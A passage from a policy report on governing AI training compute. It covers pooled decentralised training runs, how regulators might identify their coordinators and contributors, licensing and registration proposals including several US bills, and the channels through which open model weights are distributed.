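| Model | Contributors | Weights | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Up to 14 machines at a time | 10 billion | $6 \times 10^{22}$ | 32.7% |
| Covenant-72B | At least 70 participants | 72.7 billion | $4.8 \times 10^{23}$ | 67.1% |
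| Pluralis-8B | 330 machines | 8.6 billion | $3.1 \times 10^{22}$ | Not reported |
| LLaMA-2-70B, for comparison | Meta alone | 70 billion | About $8.4 \times 10^{23}$ | 65.6% |

0G Labs (2026), a blockchain company, claims in a press release to have trained a larger model, with 107 billion weights, in July 2025. It has promised to repeat the run in public and release the weights. The claim is weak evidence until outsiders can test the result, because a model can have many weights but very little training.

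### The distance to the frontier

At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest pooled runs used about a thousandth of the compute used to train leading models such as xAI's Grok 4. The compute used in pooled runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for frontier training. If both trends continued, pooled runs would catch up in five and a half years.

Growth since then looks slower. Covenant-72B used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 and came out about 15 months later. That is roughly fivefold growth a year, no faster than growth at the frontier. Two runs are weak evidence for a trend, but no larger pooled run with published results seems to have appeared by December 2026, and Pluralis-8B used only about a sixteenth of Covenant-72B's compute.

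The hardware gap may also be larger than Epoch AI estimated. Epoch put the effective speed of Covenant AI's network at $9 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP/s, about 1/300 that of a frontier data centre. At that speed, the whole Covenant-72B run would have taken six days. The round length and batch sizes that Lidin and colleagues report imply that it took at least 80 days, so the data centre was probably closer to 4,000 times faster. At the speed Epoch estimated for it, the data centre could have finished the run in under half an hour.

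Even a charitable gift can provide more compute than the largest pool. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes an open research project using computing power donated by the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive and his wife. The model uses 23 billion of its 535 billion weights at a time and was to train on 18 trillion tokens (word fragments) by 1 December. At the usual estimate of six operations per active weight per token, training would take $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, five times as much as Covenant-72B.

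The size of pooled training runs depends mainly on how many chips people contribute. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, peaked at $2.43 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP/s. Epoch AI calculates that 100 days at this speed would total about $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, roughly the compute used for GPT-4, though Kryś and colleagues warn that AI training is very different from simulating proteins. The Bitcoin network, which pays its participants, has about $30 billion of equipment. The same money spent on AI hardware could support a run of $3 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP. Epoch AI still thinks pooled runs are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade.

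### What distributed training changes for regulators

Kryś and colleagues distinguish training that a company coordinates across several sites from "decentralised" training, in which a community provides the chips and nobody is centrally in charge. They note that no training network had fully achieved decentralisation in this sense.

A company that splits training across its own sites is fairly easy to regulate when the sites are large. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a 10-gigawatt training run across about a dozen sites. Each site would be far above any proposed registration threshold, and all of them would have the same owner.

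Kryś and colleagues are more worried about orders split between cloud providers, which they call "compute structuring", because low-communication training makes this much more practical. Ansari reports that software can recognise AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic when customers cooperate, but accuracy falls when customers spread the work across providers.

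As Rahman concludes, even very low size thresholds for clusters leave a gap, although his estimates extrapolate far beyond any published distributed training run.

Kryś and colleagues also expect distributed training to spread advanced capabilities to more people, especially if companies stop publishing their models' weights. If a network really had no coordinator, officials would have no one they could order to shut it down, either during training or when people later used the model across the same scattered machines.

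Distributed training changes where the chips can be, but it doesn't reduce the number needed, and large companies can adopt any improvement that volunteers invent, so compute still matters. Distributed training could also let people train models on private data without handing it over to a company, and collectively owned models might keep a few firms from becoming too powerful. If pooled training runs stay far behind the frontier and defences against misuse improve, governments may not need to intervene at all.

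Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, is sceptical of the whole approach. In *It's Just Distributed Computing* (2025), he argues that what people call AI is a varied set of applications running on a worldwide system of computers, networks, software and data. On this view, governing AI as such would mean controlling that entire system.

Mueller's objection is a good argument against regulating every computer that can run a model, but a much weaker one against rules for the largest users of compute. A state can license lorries without licensing bicycles, even though both use the same roads. Only a few organisations currently have enough hardware for frontier training, and even Covenant-72B depended on participants with servers that cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The objection would become much stronger if home computers could together train a dangerous model, because a threshold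 low enough to cover them would cover millions of people.

### Who remains identifiable

Pluralis Research controlled who could join the Pluralis-8B training run, although Avraham and colleagues call it "permissionless". Its admission server checked each machine's hardware and software, assigned it a part of the model, and recorded the contributor's account. The server let in about 60 machines at a time and turned away 99.98% of requests, mostly because the run was full. Each admitted machine received a digital pass that soon expired, so Pluralis could remove a contributor by refusing to renew it. Pluralis also ran every machine for the first and last stages of the model, so it could have stopped training by switching them off.

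Covenant AI had less control over its contributors but still acted as the developer. Its team chose the model's design and data, and changed the training schedule when fewer people took part than expected. A program called a validator scored the contributions and selected up to 20 for each round. The law could treat whoever makes these decisions as the developer, regardless of who owns the chips.

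**Software maintainers.** A duty on everyone who publishes software for distributed training would cover the researchers who invented DiLoCo, most of whom have no connection to any pooled run. Regulating the people who control the software in a live run would make more sense. Agora's admission server can reject modified versions of its program, so whoever approves the official version has power over what the machines do. Someone who only posts code online has no such power and can't know who will use the code.

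Paying contributors in cryptocurrency gives the people behind the currency some influence, but it can be hard to establish how much. Covenant AI left Bittensor in April 2026. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, claimed Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves effectively controlled the network and had suspended payments to Covenant AI's projects. Steeves replied that he could not suspend payments and had no special privileges over other token holders. The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) notes that he did not address the claim that he controls the three people who manage the digital keys needed to upgrade the network.

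A regulator could require the holders of such keys to identify themselves and keep records of which training projects the network pays for. But it should not hold them responsible for stopping payments unless they can. Exchanges that convert the tokens into ordinary money are easier to regulate, since many already have to identify their customers.

**GPU marketplaces** are websites that match people who want to rent chips with many small owners. If a company runs the marketplace and takes the payments, it can check customers much as a cloud provider does. It can also add up what a customer rents from different owners, which none of the owners could do alone. If a blockchain program makes the matches, there may be no company with this information, and the duty to check customers would have to fall on whoever runs the website or on the larger owners.

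Marketplaces may matter even for runs that seem to rely on hobbyists. Half of the machines that contributed to Pluralis-8B had at least 504 gigabytes of ordinary memory, many times more than a typical gaming computer has. This suggests that many were servers, perhaps rented, with consumer graphics cards.

Participants in the Covenant-72B training run had to upload their results to their own storage accounts at Cloudflare, an American internet company. Cloudflare could have closed those accounts if a court had ordered it to. The organisers could have moved to another company, but probably not without interrupting the run.

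Each full-sized participant in Covenant-72B used eight B200s, which are about as fast as 18 H100s. That would have put them above the draft treaty's registration threshold but far below the American one. The organisers can't say exactly how many people took part, because the blockchain recorded only identification numbers, which can pass from one person to another. An authority would have to link those numbers to real people through chip sales, rental records or the coordinator.

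Small contributors are hardly worth pursuing. The Pluralis-8B run processed 170,000 tokens a second, or 4.2 tokens for every trillion operations its hardware could theoretically perform. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a total rated speed of about $4 \times 10^{16}$ FLOP/s, equal to that of 41 H100s, including Pluralis's own machines. By registering hundreds of contributors, an authority would have accounted for less computing power than six standard H100 servers provide.

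Courts may be willing to hold an informal network responsible as a group. In 2023, a federal court in California treated Ooki DAO, whose token holders ran a trading platform by voting, as an unincorporated association and ordered it to pay a penalty of about $640,000 and shut down its website. But nobody appeared to defend Ooki DAO, so the ruling is weak evidence of how a court would decide a contested case, or whether it would hold a contributor with one graphics card liable.

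### Rules for combined runs

A rule on common control would count together all the clusters that one company owns or directs. Suppose a company has five sites with 30,000 H100s each, connected only by ordinary long-distance links. No single site would have reached the American threshold, but the 150,000 chips together would have. The rule should cover subsidiaries and long-term rentals, because otherwise the company could avoid it by putting each site under a different name.

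Common control doesn't help with a pooled run, since the contributors are independent. The draft treaty's "same job" test fits pooled runs better, but a contributor can't be expected to know how much hardware everyone else has. The coordinator is in a much better position to report the total, because it knows the size of the model and how much data the network has processed. For Covenant-72B, the calculation fits on one line:

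$$6 \times 72.7 \times 10^{9} \times 1.1 \times 10^{12} \approx 4.8 \times 10^{23}\ \text{FLOP}$$

A sensible rule would require the coordinator to register a run before it exceeds a set amount of compute, keep records of the largest contributors, and be able to stop accepting their work. Large contributors would only have to check that the run was registered. A threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP would exempt every pooled run described here, including Covenant-72B, which used about a twentieth of that compute, and would leave universities free to experiment.

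An order to stop might not end the training. Each participant in Covenant-72B held a complete copy of the model, so some could have continued under a new coordinator. Agora is designed so that each contributor holds only one part. Pluralis itself almost certainly had all the weights, because it had machines working on all seven parts, although Avraham and colleagues say that no single party ever does. If Pluralis had obeyed an order to stop, the outside contributors could not have continued with the parts they held, because none of them had the first or the last.

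Chip records would help find training runs whose coordinator doesn't register. Rahman points out that distributed training is less efficient than training in one cluster, so it needs more chips, which gives regulators more chances to spot them in a registry. Meters built into chips could eventually measure how much work each chip does. Ansari cites an estimate that the meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had them. Neither the records nor the meters would cover the consumer graphics cards already in people's homes.

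If the coordinator is anonymous or lives in a country that won't cooperate, a government can still ban marketplaces and large contributors under its jurisdiction from working on an unregistered run. To enforce the ban on a run like Covenant-72B, it would have to find the people operating about 17 powerful servers at any one time, some of whom would probably be abroad.

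## Registering developers and licensing clusters or training runs

Registers of cluster owners do not cover developers who rent chips or the coordinators of pooled training runs, so some governments register developers or their models directly. Several American bills would go further and require permission for a site, a set of chips, a training run or a company.

### Existing registers of developers and models

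The EU's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model passing $10^{25}$ FLOP of training compute, or of learning that it will. Developers plan such runs well in advance, so the notice should usually arrive before training ends. The law presumes that such a model poses a "systemic risk", so its developer must test it, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can't refuse a notification, but it can later require a company to restrict or withdraw a model.

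New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, registers companies instead of models. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers had to start registering in November 2026. A well-funded start-up that trains an equally large model before it has any sales does not have to register.

China's rules come closest to a licence. Since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion has had to pass a security assessment and file the service with the authorities. In practice, the company can't launch the service until officials accept the filing. But these requirements apply only to public services, so a company can train a model for its own use without filing anything.

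The United States has no national register of models. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that national governments create such registers. Developers would register each frontier model before deploying it and check the entry twice a year. The entry would include the model's size, the compute and data used to train it, the hardware, the security measures and the results of any safety tests. The proposal leaves out licensing and mandatory standards to keep the burden small. Developers who failed to register would pay a percentage of their annual turnover.

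Businesses that use a frontier model would also have to verify that it is registered. This requirement is probably the most useful part of the proposal, because it would make an unregistered model hard to sell even if the authority had few inspectors. It wouldn't help with models a company uses only internally. Because registration is due before public deployment, a developer could run its most capable model in-house for months without reporting it. The EU's deadline is better in this respect.

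Registration and licensing can also work as two levels of one system. McKernon and colleagues describe the EU's chemicals law, under which companies must register any substance they make or import in quantities above one tonne a year but need special authorisation only for substances of high concern.

### What a licence adds

The burden of proof matters most when officials know little about a model. The FRONTIER Act, a US bill on safety reporting and audits, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend work on a model by emergency order. The Secretary would first have to find that the work "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to the text that Crowell & Moring quotes. There may be no good evidence that a new kind of model is either dangerous or safe. The Secretary would then have no basis for an emergency order, but a licensing authority could refuse permission because the developer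 hadn't shown that the model was safe. Much of the dispute over licensing is about whether it is worse to allow a dangerous model or to block a safe one.

A licence can also carry conditions that fit the applicant, which is hard to do in a general law. The authority might let a developer with weak security start training only after outside specialists have tried to break into its systems, and let a more careful competitor start at once.

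A law can let officials inspect registered sites without a licensing system, but a licensee who turns inspectors away risks losing the right to operate, which is usually much worse than a fine. Senator Josh Hawley's bill of September 2025 would make federal testing of the most powerful models mandatory, with fines of at least $1 million a day for noncompliance, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. A company renting 50,000 H100s at $2.50 an hour each spends $3 million a day on chips alone, so it might accept the minimum fine as a one-third surcharge and keep operating, which it couldn't legally do if it lost a required licence.

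However, the threat to revoke a license can be too drastic to be credible. An authority may well hesitate to close a company with millions of customers over a late report, so it would need smaller penalties too.

### One application under the 2024 model bill

In April 2024, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, published a complete licensing bill called the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. The center invites congressional offices to use all or part of it (*Model Legislation*, 2024). The blogger thezvi went through the text clause by clause in *RTFB*.

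Suppose a company wants to train a model with $10^{26}$ FLOP on 50,000 H100s that it owns. At 40% utilisation, this takes about 59 days. Under the bill, a new federal agency would handle the case roughly as follows:

1. The company works out which tier its model belongs to. Models trained with less than $10^{24}$ FLOP start out as "low-concern" and have no duties. Larger ones are at least "medium-concern", and models at or near the frontier are "high-concern". In 2024, a model of this size would have been at the frontier, so the company needs permits.
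2. It applies for a hardware permit for these particular chips. It has to explain how it will identify any customers, keep out hackers and prevent physical theft.
3. It applies for a training permit for this particular model. The application sets out the most capable system the company intends to build, why that would be safe, how it expects capabilities to develop during training, and a maximum compute budget with a schedule. It also includes a plan for what to do if the predictions turn out wrong, up to a complete halt.
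4. Officials score the application. Besides the plans themselves, they consider the company's insurance, its record of forecasting capabilities, its resources and its reputation.
5. They compare the score with the standard for approval, which the agency sets in its own rules, and then refuse the permit or grant it. They can attach conditions such as outside audits, attempted break-ins by security testers, a limit on compute, or compulsory insurance.
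6. The company also needs a permit to possess the weights and another to deploy the finished model to a specified group of users.

The forecasting requirement is the most original part. If the company predicts that its half-trained model will solve 20% of a set of hacking problems and the model solves 60%, the company has to follow its plan and tell the government. This warns officials during training, which a register that companies fill in before deployment wouldn't do. But the requirement only works if developers can predict such results accurately, and they often can't.

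The permit for possessing weights seems badly timed. A developer has weights from the first day of training, but officials are supposed to consider how dangerous the weights are, which nobody can measure yet. It would make more sense to combine this permit with the one for training and review it as the model improves.

Developers of medium-concern models would only have to register. They would file a training plan, test the model every month, and stop training if it scored 80% on any of the benchmarks the bill lists for high-concern systems. The academic Marin project, at about $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, would be in this tier unless its capabilities put it higher. As thezvi notes, it is strange to ask for a model's benchmark scores before anyone has trained it, and the $10^{24}$ FLOP threshold should have been higher.

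The bill offers a fast-track form of less than two pages for specialised systems, such as those for weather forecasting and fraud detection. thezvi objects that eligibility should depend on what a system can do, not on what its developer says it is for. That seems right, because otherwise a company could use the form for a very general model by describing it as a shopping assistant.

### Site, chips, training run or developer

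| Licensed object | Example | What officials can check | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site | Local planning permits | Power, cooling, buildings | What the computers do |
| Chips | Hardware permit in the 2024 model bill | Number, type and network | Developers who rent |
| Training run | Training permit in the same bill | Compute budget, schedule, test results | Reliance on the developer's own figures |
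| Developer | Charter in the Sanders–Casar bill | Management, finances, safety record | Individual models |

A site licence takes effect earliest, before the owner has spent billions of dollars on chips, and evading it would mean hiding a large building. But it is the least precise, because the authority would have to decide before it knew what the computers would be used for.

A licence for chips gives more information about what a cluster could train, but clusters keep growing. Under the 2024 bill, an owner that substantially added to its hardware would have to apply again. The largest companies install new chips almost continuously, so they would either always have an application pending or request permission for much more hardware than they need.

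Licensing each training run brings the decision closest to the danger, but it is hard to define where a run begins and ends. Developers increasingly take a finished model, train it further, release it under a new name and repeat the process. If each round counts separately, a company could stay below any threshold indefinitely, but if the rounds are added together, a small change to an old model could require a new licence. The sensible rule is probably to add up all the compute behind a model but exempt further training that uses less than, say, 1% of the total. That limit would have to cover all further rounds combined, or a company could use the exemption repeatedly to avoid needing a new licence.

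A developer licence requires the fewest decisions, because the authority examines a company once and then supervises it. But a company with an excellent record can still train a dangerous model. Also requiring licensed developers to report each large run in advance would remove much of this risk, provided the authority could halt a run it had doubts about. This combination seems the most workable design, although it gives the authority a lot of power over a few companies.

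### The strictest proposals

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP and further training of an existing model above $10^{23}$ FLOP. Developers could not ordinarily get a licence to exceed these limits. Training GPT-4 took about 20 times the first limit. Developers would have to report runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP to an international body beforehand, along with their training code, and the body could refuse them. If the body neither answered nor extended the deadline within 30 days, the developer could go ahead.

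The lower limit of $10^{22}$ FLOP is so low that many university groups would need approval for their experiments. At 40% utilisation and $2.50 per GPU-hour, that much compute costs about $18,000, and a single server with eight H100s could provide it in five weeks. The organisers of Covenant-72B, INTELLECT-1 and Pluralis-8B would also need approval, because their training runs fall between the two limits.

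In March 2026, U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214), which would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres. A site would count as an AI data centre if it exceeded 20 megawatts, enough for roughly 16,000 H100s, and either used liquid cooling or could deliver at least 20 kilowatts to one rack, slightly less than two ordinary H100 servers draw. Smaller sites would also count if their owners used them to develop or run models "at scale", a phrase the bill does not define.

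The moratorium would end only when Congress had passed laws that met a long list of conditions and expressly lifted it. The laws would have to require government approval of AI products before release, ensure that AI's economic gains benefit workers, and give local communities the power to reject new data centres. They would also have to prevent new data centres from raising anybody's electricity bill, harming the environment or receiving subsidies. Congress could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of these conditions, but until it acted, an owner would have no authority to apply to, however safe its plans were.

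S. 4214 would leave existing clusters running, so it would slow the growth of computing power without stopping any current training. It would also require the Energy Department to publish quarterly reports on every AI data centre. These would cover matters such as water, noise, wages and financing, but would not have to cover the number of chips or what is trained on them. The Department could check compliance through subpoenas and inspections and make future permits depend on compliance, but the bill contains no fine for building illegally.

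The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act targets training itself. Sanders introduced it in the Senate on 23 September as S. 5493, and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in the House a day later as H.R. 10538. It would permanently ban systems that surpass human cognitive abilities across most fields or that could destroy or disempower humanity. It would also pause work on any "advanced" system, generally one trained with at least $10^{25}$ operations. A new Secretary of Artificial Intelligence would adjust that threshold every year. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy one that was not yet public, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

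A cluster of 100,000 H100s can perform $10^{25}$ operations in about three days, so the pause would stop every leading American developer's next model. It would start at once and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). That makes its length hard to predict. If Congress passed the law but refused to fund the Department, the pause could continue for years, even though the bill describes it as temporary.

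Afterwards, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the Department, and each model would need approval before deployment. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds that the Department could inspect models and order a company to modify or disable them. Companies that broke the law could lose their authorisation and forfeit assets, and individuals who did so recklessly could go to prison for up to 20 years.

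The ban on superintelligence is much less clear than the pause, because an authority can measure operations but has no agreed test for surpassing humans "across most fields". *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, also covered systems that only matched people across a broad range of tasks, and some would say existing models already do. According to Crowell & Moring, the criteria in the introduced bill include the ability to speed up AI research and to break into secure computer systems. If either were enough on its own, the permanent ban could still cover models that companies already have.

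### Prospects after the November elections

Before the elections, the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) said the bill was unlikely to pass, although employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had endorsed it. The Democrats have since won both chambers, with majorities that Lau and colleagues put at no less than 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original sponsors, wants the party to make a pause its top priority.

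These majorities are not enough for a licensing law. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to join every Democrat. President Trump would then very probably veto the bill, since his Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before new models are released. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 31 more votes in the House and 11 more in the Senate than the Democrats have. The chance that Congress requires a licence for training before Trump's term ends in January 2029 is probably below 5%.

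A reporting law is more likely. Lau and colleagues cite a report that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act to add disclosures and audits for AI systems that help build their successors. Her Republican co-author has not yet agreed to the changes. Restrictions on data centre sites may come sooner, because they don't need Congress. According to Crowell & Moring, voters in November approved more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. Most such restrictions are probably about electricity, water and noise, so developers will try to build elsewhere, and the authorities will learn little about what they train.

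### Who would get the permits

How far a licence would protect large companies from smaller competitors depends mostly on the threshold. A run of $10^{26}$ FLOP costs about $176 million in rented chips on the assumptions used above. If an application cost $1 million, it would add 0.6% to the cost of that run, but 57% to the cost of a $10^{24}$ FLOP run. A threshold of $10^{26}$ FLOP would therefore exclude few companies that could otherwise afford to compete, but a threshold of $10^{24}$ FLOP could exclude many.

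The 2024 model bill would waive its fees for research and open-source projects and offer support for small businesses. These measures would help only a little, because preparing the application would probably cost far more than the fee. The bill also exempts existing systems, which favours the companies that already have them. Its reputation criterion should be removed, because a newcomer would do badly on it however good its plans were.

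thezvi has a further worry about reputation. If officials can refuse a company they don't feel comfortable with, they can also refuse one that has annoyed them, and the post gives Elon Musk as an example of someone who might not get a permit. This isn't far-fetched. In November 2026, President Trump personally lobbied Nvidia's board to reinstate its chief executive, as Lau and colleagues report. A president who takes that much interest in a company's management would presumably take an interest in its licence.

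The usual remedy is to write precise criteria, give reasons for each refusal and let applicants appeal to a court. But thezvi points out that companies will look for ways around precise rules. If officials may not consider whether an applicant is acting in bad faith, the rules have to be strict enough to be safe even for applicants who are, and honest companies have to follow them too. The 2024 bill relies more on officials' judgement and tries to keep those officials independent. Senior officials could not own AI stocks or have worked for a leading developer in the previous three years, and they could not lobby for three years after leaving. These restrictions would reduce the industry's influence but not the president's, since the president would appoint the head of the agency with the Senate's consent.

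Governments can also put pressure on AI companies without a licensing law. LawAI, a legal research group, criticises a recent US government intervention against an AI company as improvised, based on questionable legal authority, and lacking due process. It wants Congress to fix this through legislation. This is a good argument for setting out the government's powers in law, but a weaker one for licensing, because a law could provide for emergency orders and appeals without requiring everyone to ask for permission first.

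Emergency powers need their own limits. Replying to a critic who claimed that the 2024 bill's emergency powers could last six months, Green-Lowe writes in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* that they would lapse after two unless the president approved them. This would protect companies from an overzealous agency only if the president disagreed with it.

### The cost of waiting

If the company with 50,000 H100s had to leave them idle for 60 days while officials considered its application, it would lose about $180 million, slightly more than the training run would cost. In practice, it could apply while the cluster was still under construction or use the chips to serve customers in the meantime. But a competitor could still gain two months on it, which might be worth more than the $180 million.

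American drug licensing offers some evidence on how much delay matters. A 1962 law required companies to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe before selling it. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that new drugs fell from about 42 a year before the law to about 16 a year afterwards. The law was probably not the only cause, since pharmaceutical research also became less productive in Britain, where the rules were looser.

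In 1992, Congress let the Food and Drug Administration charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and in return the agency agreed to target dates for its decisions. The median time to approve a standard new drug fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster access to drugs had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They estimated that at most 56,000 years of life were lost to drugs later withdrawn as unsafe.

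A licensing agency can become much faster if it has enough staff and a deadline, and the extra mistakes may do less harm than the delay did. An AI authority could have both too, but its job would be harder. Drug reviewers can rely on clinical trials, while nobody has an equally reliable test of whether a model is dangerous. More staff won't help much until such tests exist. A mistake could also do much more harm, and the harm would fall on people who never chose to use the model.

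Under the draft treaty, an application counts as approved if the authority doesn't respond, which would press the authority to decide quickly. This rule suits small runs, where a mistake matters less. For the largest runs, an understaffed authority would approve the most dangerous applications by accident, so no response should probably count as refusal, with the applicant free to challenge it in court.

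### Training abroad instead

If one country requires a licence, developers can train in another. A reader commenting on *RTFB* compares this to experiments that make viruses more dangerous, arguing that American restrictions merely move the work to places such as Norway and Wuhan. The reader gives no figures, and the comparison is imperfect because a virus laboratory is much easier to set up abroad than a cluster of 100,000 AI chips.

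The strictest bills include measures against relocation. The moratorium bill would ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws. No country appears to have laws that meet all the bill's conditions, so the ban would at first apply to every country, including close allies. The superintelligence bill would commit the United States to seeking international agreements and coordinating export controls with its allies.

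In the short run, control over chips would make it hard for a developer to avoid licensing by moving abroad, because few countries have enough spare chips and electricity for a frontier training run. But in the longer run, an export ban would give foreign governments and companies a strong reason to buy from Huawei or design their own chips.

The risk also depends on how strict the licence is. A company is unlikely to move its staff and largest clusters abroad to avoid a $1 million application, but it might well move them to avoid a pause with no fixed end. Chinese developers would not have to move. The moratorium bill's findings quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down, but only if other countries did the same.

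## How model weights are distributed, and who can be identified

A licence for developers or training runs does not determine what happens to a finished model. If the developer publishes the weights, other people store, convert and resell them, so a rule about publication has to assign duties to someone in that chain. The largest hosts are well-known companies that an authority could easily contact, but most people who download a model are unidentified even to the site they download it from.

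### From Moonshot AI's upload to a user's machine

On 27 July 2026, the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI published the weights of its model Kimi K3, as Lv (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. The release caused a political stir in Washington, but the weights travelled in the usual way:

1. Moonshot AI uploaded them to Hugging Face, the largest model hub. A model hub is a website that stores models uploaded by its users and offers them for download.
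2. Hugging Face began sending the files to anyone who asked, including programs that fetch models without a person ever opening the website.
3. Other publishers converted the weights and uploaded the results as derivative models, meaning models made from another model's weights. In the notes to its own version, Nvidia (2026) dates the upload to 14 August, 18 days after the original.
4. Companies with enough chips could load the model onto their servers and sell access to its answers, which is called hosted inference. Moonshot AI sells such access itself.
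5. Users downloaded one of the versions and ran it on their own machines.

Moonshot AI published Kimi K3 under its own name, so an authority knows whom to contact, although the company answers to Chinese law. Lv's press report mentions a modified version of the MIT licence, a very permissive standard text, but Moonshot AI's own page, *Kimi K3*, names a separate "Kimi K3 License" and is the better source.

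When a user runs a converted copy, Moonshot AI may have no connection with the file or the user. Outsiders do most of the conversion. GGUF is a file format for running models on ordinary computers, and The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) counts 28,531 GGUF versions of models from Alibaba's Qwen family, only 54 of which were published by Alibaba's Qwen team. The article summarises a Hugging Face report. According to the same report, as quoted by Constellation Research, the third-largest source of derivatives is Unsloth, a community account that publishes converted models. A licence that covered only original developers would leave out most of the people who put files on the hub.

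### The channels and the people behind them

| Channel | Publisher | Host | What the host knows about the user | Law that reaches the host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Named company or pseudonymous account | Hugging Face | Often only an internet address | US, also EU |
| ModelScope | Account, normally with a verified identity | Alibaba | Internet address or account | China |
| Civitai | Often a pseudonymous account | Civitai | Internet address or account | US |
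| Code hosts, such as GitHub | Account | Microsoft, for GitHub | Internet address or account | US, for GitHub |
| Cloud catalogues | Developer or the cloud company | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Nvidia | Usually a customer account | Mostly US, plus the data centre's country |
| Hosted inference | Whoever offers the service | The same company | Usually a paying customer | The company's country |
| Mirrors | The original publisher | Sometimes unknown | Internet address | Wherever the mirror is |
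| Peer-to-peer sharing | Sometimes unknown | Every participant | Internet address | Each participant's country |
| Private copies | None | The holder | Everything, if it is the holder's own staff | The holder's country |

**Model hubs.** Hugging Face knows its large publishers well. For example, it has an agreement with Ai2, an American nonprofit research institute, that roughly triples Ai2's storage to nearly two petabytes, enough for about 1,400 copies of Kimi K3, and lifts the usual limits on its traffic (Ai2, 2026). A hobbyist needs little more than an email address to publish, but a large upload can also leave a payment record. Hugging Face sells extra public storage from $12 per terabyte a month, so someone who had to buy two terabytes to repost Kimi K3 would pay about $24 a month.

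The hub has much less information about downloaders. Some publishers "gate" their models, so users must accept conditions or share their details before downloading. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that, among the most popular models on Hugging Face, those requiring users to share information made up 1.2% of downloads in 2025, and those only requiring users to accept conditions made up another 2.4%. For most of the other downloads, an investigator would have to start from an internet address and ask the user's internet provider for a name.

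ModelScope is Alibaba's hub, and Moonshot AI's page for Kimi K3 links to it. Chinese law requires online services to verify publishers' identities, usually through a phone number. The Chinese authorities can therefore probably identify a ModelScope publisher more easily than the American authorities can identify a Hugging Face publisher, but an American regulator would have to ask the Chinese government for a ModelScope publisher's name. Civitai, an American hub, specialises in image models and the small add-ons that adapt them to a particular style or subject. Individuals using pseudonyms make many of these add-ons.

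**Code hosts** distribute model weights less often than the software that runs them. GitHub limits each file attached to a software release to about two gigabytes, so anyone publishing Kimi K3 there would have to split its weights into more than 600 files.

**Cloud catalogues** are lists of models that a cloud company has prepared for its customers. Nvidia's catalogue includes Kimi K3. Cloud companies are the easiest hosts to regulate because they already bill their customers and could extend their identity checks for chip rentals to the models run on those chips.

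**Hosted inference** lets people use an open-weight model without possessing the weights, so a model's use can grow without appearing in download figures. Xiaomi released MiMo-V2-Flash in December 2025, and by January it was producing 27.2% of the text that leading open models generated through OpenRouter, a company that passes users' requests to many providers. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found no comparable number of downloads on Hugging Face. A provider can stop serving a model or refuse a customer, which makes this channel much easier to control than downloads. Stripe, a payments company with experience of identity checks, agreed in August 2026 to buy OpenRouter for $7.5 billion, according to Semafor's *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for nearly $13 billion*.

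**Mirrors** copy a hub's files or pass them on from another address. People in China, where the authorities blocked Hugging Face in 2023, use mirrors to get its models. The original publisher's name usually stays on the model, but the mirror's operator may be unknown, and a mirror with thousands of users may appear to the hub as a single downloader.

**Peer-to-peer sharing** needs no central host. With BitTorrent, the most common system, the publisher posts a short link that identifies the files by digital fingerprints. Each downloader collects pieces from other participants, checks them against the fingerprints and passes them on. Some publishers identify themselves, as the French company Mistral did when it released its first model this way in September 2023. Downloaders can be more exposed than on a hub, because anyone who joins can see the other participants' internet addresses. But many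 people hide their addresses with a virtual private network, which routes their traffic through somebody else's computer.

**Private copies** leave no record outside the organisation or home that holds them. Lambert and Brand point out that a company can download a model once, copy it to all its own servers and still count as a single download. These copies can survive the removal of the original, and a regulator would normally learn about them only from the holder or an informant.

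### Kimi K3 and a laptop model

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. Moonshot AI released them in a format called MXFP4, which stores each weight in 4 bits. Eight bits make one byte, so the file size is roughly

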